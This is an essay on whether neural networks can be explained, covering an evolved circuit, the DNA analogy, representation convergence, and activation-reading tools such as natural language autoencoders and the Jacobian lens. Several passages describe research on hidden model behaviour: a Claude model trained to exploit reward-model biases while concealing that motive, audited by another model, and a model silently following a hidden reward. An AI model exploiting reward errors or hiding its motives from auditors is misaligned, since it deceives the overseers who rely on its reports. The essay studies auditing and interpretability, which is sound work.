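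Such a search can produce strange results. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson describes evolving a circuit on a chip made of small cells that software can reconnect. He used a 100-cell corner of the chip, and a string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Engineers would normally give such a circuit a clock, but this one had none, and its cells reacted about 100,000 times too quickly to time the waves by themselves.

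Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored the output. It kept the best string and produced 49 more by combining and mutating strings, choosing the high scorers more often as parents. The best circuit in the first generation did not respond to the input. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other.

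To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary, and several of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. Holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit, even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

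The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening. On a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

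Later analysis explained part of the circuit's behavior. The disconnected cells lie beside or along the path of signals whose timing is critical, and they slightly alter the delays. But the circuit seems completely inactive while the input is high, and it still responds correctly to the length of the pulse within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked. The researchers guessed that some slow build-up or loss of electric charge in the silicon acted as the timer, but they couldn't confirm it.

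Nothing in a neural network is hidden in quite this way, because its calculation doesn't involve stray electromagnetic fields and its list of weights includes every connection. The circuit is more like an organism in this respect, since Thompson's 1,800 bits worked only on a particular piece of silicon at a suitable temperature, just as DNA works only in a suitable cell.

The tangled wiring is more relevant to networks. Thompson explains that human designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they couldn't understand what they were building. Evolution had no such restriction, and nothing in the encoding encouraged separate parts. But blind optimisation can also produce separate parts. Biological evolution produced hearts and kidneys, and ordinary training seems to have produced many neurons with one main function. The circuit is good evidence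 that a working system needn't have a readable design, but it doesn't support Ball's stronger expectation that such systems will stay inscrutable.

### What the comparison supports

The genome shows that people can have a complete code and still not understand what it does. Even if DNA and weights are not closely alike, this is enough to show that publishing a model's weights, or being able to measure every activation, doesn't by itself make the model transparent.

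Biology also shows that people can use what they understand long before they understand everything. Bacteria were making human insulin decades before anyone had read the whole human genome. Researchers later found that every pulse returns Thompson's circuit to a known state, so it is very unlikely to start malfunctioning after a long period of normal operation. They could conclude this without knowing how the circuit measured time. Similarly, someone might rule out a particular behavior in a network without explaining everything else it does.

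But the comparison is a poor guide to how hard networks are to explain, so researchers have to find that out by studying networks directly. Nobody can predict a person's life from their DNA, partly because so much of that life depends on things outside the DNA. That problem doesn't arise with the weights of a network whose input is known. Biology's successes don't transfer easily to networks either, because they relied on physical parts and related species.

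## The argument that a more capable mind would find networks transparent

Nobody has fully explained a large network, but the obstacle may be human. Lillicrap and Kording, who doubt that people can understand networks trained on complicated tasks, allow that superhuman AI might be able to. The argument for that possibility has four premises:

1. Everything that determines a network's output is in its weights and its input, and anyone who has these can read them without error.
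2. Opacity is relative to a knower.
3. A compact account of the network exists, meaning a description that is much shorter than the list of weights and still predicts what the network does.
4. A sufficiently capable mind could find that account at a feasible cost.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should conclude that some possible mind would find a large network transparent, however baffling people find it. Only the last premise depends on how much computing the search would take. Someone could accept the first two and still reject the third.

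### Is everything there to read?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes having all the numbers from the start as a reversal of the usual order of science. Other scientists observe something and look for the mathematics behind it, whereas network researchers start with all the mathematics and need experiments to understand it.

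But people rarely use a network on its own. The program around it picks each token, and may also let the model search the web, run code or consult other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining the model alone may not explain such a system, because a feature inside the model may only point to something stored elsewhere. For example, when a chatbot looks up tomorrow's weather, the forecast is stored on a website and not in the model's weights.

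The premise still holds if "input" covers everything that reaches the model, including the weather page. The surrounding program is software too, and engineers can record what it does. On this reading, though, the weights determine only how the model responds to a given input, not which inputs it will receive.

### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys defined opacity as relative to a knower, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that whether an explanation is good depends on the concepts people already have and what they want to do. A rough account may be enough for someone who wants to suppress a fault, but it would be useless to someone who has to guarantee that the fault never returns.

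Yet a system that is opaque to some minds may be opaque to all. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results. Some minds could memorise more of the list than others, but almost certainly none could explain it with anything much shorter than the list, because it has no pattern. If a network's weights are like that, a more capable mind could remember more of them but couldn't explain them any better.

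People's failure to explain a network is poor evidence that its weights have no explanation. The networks that multiply looked like a mess until researchers put the numbers in the right order. So the second premise rules out the argument that nobody could ever explain a network because nobody has, but it gives no reason to think an explanation exists.

### Does a compact account exist?

A more capable mind would probably not find most possible networks transparent. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, shows that as programs get longer, the share of them that have a much shorter algorithm falls towards zero, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ descriptions of 500 bits or less. Once we fix a rule for turning descriptions into programs, each description gives only one program, so fewer than one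 program in 2⁴⁹⁹ has a description half its length or shorter. A network's weights are also a string of bits, and Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect a typical setting of them to have a short algorithm.

But training doesn't produce random weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of image networks, points out that only certain sets of weights do well on real tasks, and asks whether those sets share properties that would allow a more condensed description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to think they do. A network that gets new examples right must have picked up regularities in its training data, and those regularities make a shorter description possible.

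Every trained network can be described by its training code, random starting numbers and training data, which together determine the final weights. This description may be short, but it explains little. For the network that adds modulo 113, a short program can generate all the data, so about a page of code should be enough to reproduce its 227,000 weights. Someone with only that page probably wouldn't guess that the network adds with waves. For a language model, the description isn't short, because it includes trillions of words of text. For vision, the 2020 review similarly raises the question of whether we are "doomed to carry around the full ImageNet dataset" as part of the explanation.

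A compact account can also predict a network's answers but be wrong about how the network reaches them. The line of code "(a + b) % 113" gives nearly all the same answers as the addition network, but it does not use waves as the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if its outputs match the network's, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps match too. The third premise, as stated, requires only matching outputs. A mind that wanted to know how the network works, or why it makes a rare mistake, would also need the steps.

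How short could an account of a language model be? Lillicrap and Kording argue that much of what people know about the world doesn't compress. They cite an estimate that a person knows roughly 30,000 categories of object, and suggest that people know more than a few bytes about each one, possibly megabytes. The total depends heavily on where in that range the true figure lies:

| Information per category | Total | Compared with the weights of Qwen3-32B | Roughly equivalent to |
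|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte | 30 megabytes | 2,000 times smaller | 50 novels |
| 1 megabyte | 30 gigabytes | about half the size | 50,000 novels |

A person could read 50 novels in a year or two, but nobody could read 50,000. An account as long as 50,000 novels would barely be compact. Between these lengths, there may be accounts that are much shorter than the weights but still too long for any person to read. A mind with more memory and speed would have a real advantage in understanding those.

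Chris Olah expects something like this. Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes Olah's hope that researchers could turn a network into code that people can understand, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. The kernel is the core of a widely used operating system and has tens of millions of lines. Hardly anyone could read all of it, but programmers can still find and fix faults because they can understand each part and see how the parts fit together.

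The evidence from real networks is mixed. Researchers have found compact explanations of networks that do addition and of some small circuits in language models, but not of ARC's network with 432 weights. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, adds a case from chess. Strong chess programs search many possible continuations before they move. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million weights to judge positions without any search. It played fast chess at grandmaster level but was weaker than the program it had learned from, and strong play appeared only in large networks.

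This suggests that good judgement in chess has no very short description. It doesn't prove it, because the researchers were training networks rather than looking for the shortest possible rule. Nobody has yet produced a compact account of any large network, but the third premise seems likely to be true of much of what these networks do, because they handle new cases so well. It is less likely to be true of the arbitrary facts they store.

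### A mind that does all the arithmetic

Suppose a mind can run a whole network in its head. Qwen 3.8 27B performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 27 trillion multiplications. The mind does them instantly and without error, so it can predict every reply before the model gives it. Is the network transparent to this mind?

The philosopher Dennett considered a similar case about people in *True Believers*, which Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* traces to an objection by Robert Nozick. Martians of vastly superior intelligence predict everything that happens on Wall Street by tracking subatomic particles, without needing ideas such as "broker" or "bid". Dennett replied that they would still miss a real pattern. They might predict every movement of a broker's fingers as the broker phones in an order for shares, yet not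 see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

The same is true of the network. When Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, the mind can predict "Austin" and give the exact value of every activation. It may not have noticed that the model would reach the same answer by the same route if asked about Houston, or that replacing the features for Texas with those for California would give "Sacramento". It could find out by running those cases too, but it would learn about only one case from each run.

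Running a network on examples isn't enough to answer many questions about it. Suppose someone asks whether a model would ever reveal a certain password. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, far too many for any physical mind to run one by one. The mind could test only a sample, as people do now, and a prompt outside the sample might still reveal the password. To rule that out, it would need to know something about how the network works that holds for every prompt.

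A network can be transparent in two ways. It is transparent by simulation to anyone who can work out its output for any input. It is transparent by explanation to someone who knows which patterns in its workings produce its outputs, and can use them to answer questions about cases nobody has run. Any computer that runs Qwen already works out its outputs, but few people would say it understands Qwen. If the argument were only about simulation, it would need only its first premise and a fast computer, and its conclusion would be true but uninteresting. To show that a network would be transparent by explanation, the argument also needs the two premises about a compact account.

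A defender might reply that a mind this powerful would also notice the patterns. That may be true, but then the network is transparent because the mind notices the patterns, and the arithmetic only supplies the data. The mind could also do this only if there were patterns to notice.

*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* describes the objection that Dennett's view seems to make having beliefs depend on who is watching, since we need to talk about beliefs and the Martians don't. Dennett replies that the patterns exist whether or not a given observer needs them. Likewise, whether a network uses a feature for Texas doesn't depend on who is studying it, even though opacity is relative to a knower. Researchers can test whether the network uses the feature by changing it and seeing what happens.

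### Would its concepts match ours?

A more capable mind might understand a network but be unable to explain it to us. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if a network relies on it but nobody could translate it into terms that people understand. If networks contain many important alien concepts, a mind that shared those concepts might find the networks transparent while people never could.

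There is some reason to expect such concepts. Hill, in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, asks why anyone would expect a network to recognise a dog by its wet nose, ears and fur just because people describe dogs that way. People once explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and we would be astonished to find those in a network. Hill thinks networks seem mysterious because we try to force their results into our own categories.

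On the other side, different learners may arrive at the same concepts because they are learning about the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks converge on a shared way of representing reality as they improve, whatever kind of data they learn from. They tested this with pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Language models that predicted text better had lists that overlapped more with those of the vision models, even though they had learned only from text. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also had representations more similar to one another's.

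Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because few ways of representing the world work well for many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. If they are right, a very capable mind would probably share many concepts with a very capable network.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later showed, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that wider and deeper networks can score higher on measures of similarity by chance alone. They estimated this effect by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions. After they corrected for it, the evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement of items largely disappeared, but the same items still tended to be near one another in different models.

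In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then found that this agreement was only coarse. A vision model and a language model shared on average about 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pictures, but only 0.08 in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to 100–250 words. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed strongly in the larger collections.

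Researchers still disagree about how to describe what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the earlier comparisons simultaneously changed how local the comparison was and whether it looked at which items are related or at the numerical distances between them. It finds more convergence in the relations than in the distances.

These results are fairly encouraging for a mind trying to read a language model, if that mind also learned from text. It would probably share the model's fine distinctions as well as its broad categories. A mind that had learned about the world differently might share only the broad categories. But people wrote the text and took most of the photographs, so some of the agreement may reflect human interests more than the structure of reality. Hill makes a similar point about word lists in which "king" and "queen" differ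 in much the same way as "male" and "female". The models learned from human language, so they would be expected to reproduce its structure.

There are few clear examples of alien concepts. Adding with waves is odd, but it uses trigonometry, which people have understood for centuries. The shortage of examples is weak evidence that alien concepts are rare, because researchers mostly report the features they recognise and might mistake an alien one for noise.

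Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture, which they call *Explanatory Optimism*, is that people could understand everything important in a neural network, given enough time, good explanations and tools to extend their memory. They offer no proof, but they compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison is only suggestive, since a mind could simulate a network by doing all the arithmetic and still not explain the network. If the conjecture is true, a more capable mind would understand networks sooner than people would, but people could eventually follow any explanation it had.

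### Olah's curve

Olah has suggested that readability rises and falls as networks become more capable. According to Hubinger's essay, the simplest models are easy to read. Somewhat more capable ones are hard to read because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models approach human level, their concepts become crisp and easier to recognise. Beyond that, Olah guessed, the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

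Hubinger thinks the final fall in Olah's curve may occur only because the reader is human. With enough help from AI, people might find that networks stay readable or become more so. This is an application of the second premise, since the same network would be hard for one reader and easy for another.

In a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah later described the curve as a vague intuition from a talk in about 2017. The intuition came from looking at image networks. Among networks that recognised handwritten digits, one with no middle layer was easy to understand, and one with a single middle layer was very hard. AlexNet was clearer, and InceptionV1 clearer still. Olah listed several other possible reasons for this pattern. The small networks may have memorised quirks of easy data, the later ones may have had less superposition, or the trend may be peculiar to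 vision.

Neel Nanda objected in the same discussion that language models don't follow the curve, because those with one layer are easier to interpret than large ones. Another reader pointed to a study in which scale alone did not make vision models easier to interpret. Cammarata's more recent experiments also count against part of the idea, because the smaller versions of InceptionV1 had coarser concepts instead of confused ones. Even crisp concepts don't guarantee a readable network, because larger language models use many more neurons for each token.

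The predicted fall beyond human level matters most for the argument, but it is still largely untested. Cammarata's finding that most neurons are readable came from Qwen3-32B, which is far from the most capable model of 2026.

### A week to read DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim about genomes in their book, where they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design new forms of life. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, replies that their own account of grown systems counts against this.

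The book uses the peacock to illustrate how unpredictable such systems are. Early peahens happened to prefer males with large tails, which led to ever larger tails. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if evolution ran again, the result would be wildly different, and "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are." Lee agrees and thinks the point applies to living things in general. Some systems are so complex that no intellect could fully understand them. Even a superintelligence would have to test its ideas with experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

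But Yudkowsky and Soares don't contradict themselves, because the peacock example is about predicting what evolution will produce, whereas cracking DNA means reading what it has already produced. Similarly, nobody could tell from the training code alone whether the lamp network would learn to count or to compare, because that depends on its random starting weights. But the finished weights show which it learned.

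Lee has a stronger case about designing new life. The designer chooses the genome and so doesn't have to forecast evolution, but has to predict what the genome will grow into. Development is far more repeatable than evolution, as identical twins show, but people still find it very hard to predict. The Venter Institute's first minimal genome didn't produce a living cell, and only one of the 11 gene-editing systems that Evo designed worked. A more capable mind should fail less often, but it would still need facts about cells that aren't in the DNA, and it couldn't deduce the results of measurements that nobody has made.

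*The Structure of Opacity* separates problems that need a better idea, which a superintelligence would be very good at solving, from those that need missing data or have no shortcut. Medicine has both kinds. Only around 600 of the roughly 11,000 known human diseases have an approved treatment. Better ideas would help with many of the rest, but a drug's effect on the whole body often can't be predicted, so someone has to run a trial and wait for the result.

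Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AIs would have to spend some time on physical tests, but that this probably wouldn't hinder a superintelligence much. They expect such machines to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, a machine could do about 190 years' worth of human thinking in a week, but its laboratory experiments would have run for only a week. Fast-growing bacteria can go through hundreds of generations in that time, while a mouse pregnancy takes about three weeks.

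A week might therefore be enough for some work on bacteria. For animals, it would be enough only if existing data contained nearly everything the machine needed, and nobody knows whether they do. Lee is right that experiments could limit the speed of progress. But Lee gives little reason to think that no mind will ever understand an organism, since slow experiments would only delay that understanding.

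### Experiments at computer speed

Lee's objection is much weaker for networks, because an experiment on a network is a computation and doesn't require waiting for anything to grow. Researchers can also copy the network and run tests in parallel. If a thousand copies each finished a test every ten seconds, they would complete about 60 million tests in a week.

Some questions about networks would still take time to answer. If an AI system negotiates with people or trades in a market, its effects depend on how others respond, and nobody can speed that up by copying the network. Lee's examples of wars and elections fit this case, but how a network turns an input into an output is a separate question.

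Fast experiments also don't guarantee an explanation. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and sixty million tests would cover almost none of them. To learn about the rest, a mind would have to find patterns that hold beyond the cases it had tried.

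## What AI systems can already read inside other networks

Language models already describe what is happening inside other language models, and they can work through far more activations than a person could ever read. How well they do this is partial evidence about whether a mind far more capable than ours would find large networks easy to understand, which nobody can test directly yet.

### Turning activations into sentences

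In May 2026 Anthropic published a method called the natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses activations and then rebuilds them, but the compressed version is a few short passages of English instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with a target model, the one they want to understand, and make two altered copies of it. The method then works like this:

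1. Run the target model on some text and record its activations at one layer for one token.
2. Give this list of numbers to the first copy, the activation verbalizer, in the place where it would normally receive a word. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. Give only those passages to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces a new list of numbers.
4. Measure the squared distance between the new list and the original. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and adjust the verbalizer to favour descriptions that led to a small distance.

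The copies need preparation because a language model has never received one of its own activations as though it were a word. At first, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So the team had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read ordinary passages and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained both copies on these guesses before the main training. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from the style of the guesses, because the distance between two lists of numbers doesn't depend on whether the verbalizer's text is readable.

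The team scores the result by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Suppose that always guessing the mean activation gives an average squared distance of 0.50, and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means its reconstruction is perfect. After learning from Claude's guesses, the copies typically scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

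### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6 while it completed a rhyme. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit.

To test whether this reflected a real plan, the team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation:

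new activation = old activation + strength × (rebuilt from edited text − rebuilt from original text)

When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

Adding an activation built from the word "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" even if it had never planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The team asked the model for a random odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the team edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no number for it to copy. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model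 was using. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and it doesn't seem to occur in the version Anthropic sells to the public.

NLAs have also helped researchers find a real fault in training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, in one case even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found questions that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

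### Descriptions that are false but work

NLA descriptions contain many false details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* lists the accuracy of Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6:

| What the claim was about | Share of claims that were accurate |
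|---|---|
| The theme of the text | 64% |
| A particular person, place or thing | 28% |
| A specific detail | 24% |

Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and put little weight on any single claim. They can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

Training an NLA to produce good reconstructions does not necessarily weed out false descriptions. The same study tested this with NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one NLA, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in the starting guesses false. This NLA began far behind an ordinary one but nearly caught up, with a final FVE of 0.68 compared with 0.70. An AI judge then checked both NLAs' descriptions against the text and scored the first NLA's claims as 0.7% accurate and the ordinary one's as 7.6%.

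One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to lie about everything else. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67, so most of the score may come from that part. Training did remove statements that were merely useless. When the researchers had Claude express a love of ancient Carthage in all its guesses, nearly all of these references soon disappeared, presumably because they took up space without helping the reconstructor. Anthropic's NLA was much more accurate despite an FVE of only 0.61, so larger models may do better.

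In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims in NLA descriptions one at a time. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the test misses some claims that matter. Still, the reconstruction score seems to depend on a description's gist, since paraphrasing the whole description did little harm, while hiding its main words ruined the reconstruction.

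Dingeto also found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in a made-up setting where the true content of every activation was known. This could happen in the first lamp network, whose two neurons have only three possible pairs of activations: 0 and 0, 1 and 0, and 2 and 1. A verbalizer could describe these as "sunny", "cloudy" and "raining". If the reconstructor learned the same code, it would rebuild every activation perfectly, for an FVE of 1, even though the descriptions had nothing to do with switches. Anthropic's team checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and found little sign of such codes.

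*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes between identifying an activation and explaining what it does. Suppose a description reads, "This state occurs with words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second half could be false or missing without affecting the score. Editing a description and watching the model's behaviour, as in the experiment with rewards, is a much better test of what the activation does.

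### AI agents as auditors

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs could help an AI agent investigate another model. The researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a secret motive. They first gave it invented documents about a research paper listing 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the invented paper listed a preference for chocolate as one of the biases.

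The auditor was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target and use tools on it. To win, it had to discover that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, auditors won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found "known reward model biases" or a similar phrase in the NLA descriptions.

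This is an improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the verbalizer from a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. The choice of layer also mattered. NLA output for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor using it could easily have missed the motive. Auditors who could search the data from the first stage of training often found the invented documents almost immediately, without looking inside the model.

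Auditors may also need to investigate a modified copy of a model when nobody has trained an NLA for that copy. Researchers have studied this problem using copies trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the original model's verbalizer, unchanged, to such copies. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead has the verbalizer describe the difference between the copy's activations and the original's, which revealed the secret word for most of the models. On the harder task of detecting models that had become misaligned, this second method did better than studying behaviour alone but worse than the best existing ways of comparing two models.

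The method takes a lot of compute because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Describing one layer of a 1,000-token reply therefore takes about half a million tokens. Anyone who wanted the full description would have to read a text as long as several novels, and much of it would be false.

### What the Jacobian lens reads

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a much simpler tool, the Jacobian lens. The lens needs no second language model. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains how to build it:

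1. Take one layer of the model and calculate how a slight change in its activations at one token would change the last layer's activations at that token and every later one. These are slopes, like the ones used in training.
2. Average the slopes over many positions in 1,000 samples of text. The result is a single table of numbers for that layer.
3. To read an activation, multiply it by the table, then use the model's own final step to convert the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

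An activation may promote a word for reasons specific to one sentence. Averaging filters out these effects and leaves the words that the activation tends to promote in general.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. Each word has its own direction in the activations, so the researchers could measure the strengths of "spider" and "ant" and swap them, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

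They repeated this on 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. When they swapped that step for another, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new step 54% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70% of the time. The lens can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number at the top of the list was first 21, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49.

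But the lens covers only a small part of what a model represents. The researchers recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about a concept, and split them into a part that the lens could express, using 16 words, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to change its answer by swapping one part at a time:

| What they swapped | Share of the concept's variance | New item reached the model's top five answers |
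|---|---|---|
| The part the lens could express | 6–7% | 59% of trials |
| The remainder | about 93% | 5% of trials |

The small part strongly affects what the model outputs about a concept, but the model uses the remainder for other tasks. While the model was processing a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside it. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone relying on the lens would learn what the model could report about the language, but not how it wrote in it.

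The lens also gives mostly meaningless results in the first third of the model. It can name only concepts that fit in one token, though *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) develops a way to score longer phrases. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that, in open models, the lens is better than other simple methods of its kind at picking out features that change slowly over a text and affect the output.

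### Reading activations is not reading weights

Both tools mainly show what a model represents at a given moment, but not how the weights produced that representation. For the spider question, the lens shows "spider" and then "8", and swapping the animals confirms that the first leads to the second. Neither result shows how the weights connect webs with spiders or spiders with eight legs. The lens uses the weights to calculate its slopes, but it combines the effects of all the later layers into one table, which hides the separate steps.

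Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in NLAs, which can't currently show how a model combines representations across layers or what algorithms it uses. In the case of the Russian answers, the descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, but the researchers had to look in the training data to find out why.

There is less evidence that AI can read weights. GPT-6 Astra identified which video game a network plays from its 17,253 weights, which is impressive, but this is possible without knowing how the network chooses moves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how a target model's answer would change if one of its activations were replaced. This comes somewhat closer to testing knowledge of how a model works. A model that can make these predictions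 has learned something about what the activation causes, though not necessarily which weights are responsible.

### Do stronger interpreters explain more?

If greater capability makes networks easier to understand, a stronger model should be better at explaining a given network. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They took features that a sparse autoencoder had found in it and trained several models to describe what kinds of text activated each feature. These models included a copy of Llama-3.1-8B itself and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

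The two Llama models use activation lists of different lengths, so the larger one needed an extra table of numbers to convert the smaller one's activations into a form it could use. Li and colleagues tried two versions of this table. One started from random numbers, and the other had already learned to match the two models' activations on ordinary text. They tested all the models on new features, then on whole activations, which they had not trained on. For the whole activations, they used each description to predict where the activation would be strong, and measured the correlation with the truth:

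| Model writing the descriptions | Agreement with existing feature labels (out of 100) | Correlation for whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, describing itself | 76 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, table already trained | 74 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random table | 64 | 0.13 |
| No model: copy the label of the most similar known feature | 59 | 0.39 |

The larger model was no better than Llama-3.1-8B on features and clearly worse on whole activations, where it did worse even than copying the nearest label. Llama-3.1-8B seems to have had an advantage because it already used the activations it was describing. Training the table more than doubled the larger model's correlation, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in converting the activations rather than understanding what they represented.

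A model nearly nine times as large did not explain the smaller one better, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that capability brings transparency. More capability could still help, because both models are weak by 2026 standards. A much more capable mind could learn the other model's format, or run a copy of the model and use it as an instrument. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) also found that compact models could read a different model's activations better than some existing verbalizers could. Their method rebuilds the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text, so a person can inspect the rebuilt text.

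Anthropic's results also leave the question open. The NLA for Opus 4.6 outperformed those for two smaller Claude models on four of five tests, but each NLA described its own model. Opus 4.6 may therefore be a better interpreter or just an easier model to describe.

Better training has also brought limited gains. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced models that answer a researcher's questions about an activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training of these models in four ways, which made them more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle can often infer the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text, without describing anything the target model did with it.

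### Who explains the interpreter?

A verbalizer is a large neural network, and nobody can fully explain how it turns an activation into a sentence. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that researchers who use such tools give up some trustworthiness in exchange for richer descriptions. A simple tool that only measures one direction in the activations can't invent a detail such as a white jacket. Using a second verbalizer to explain the first would leave us with the same problem, because the second would also need explaining.

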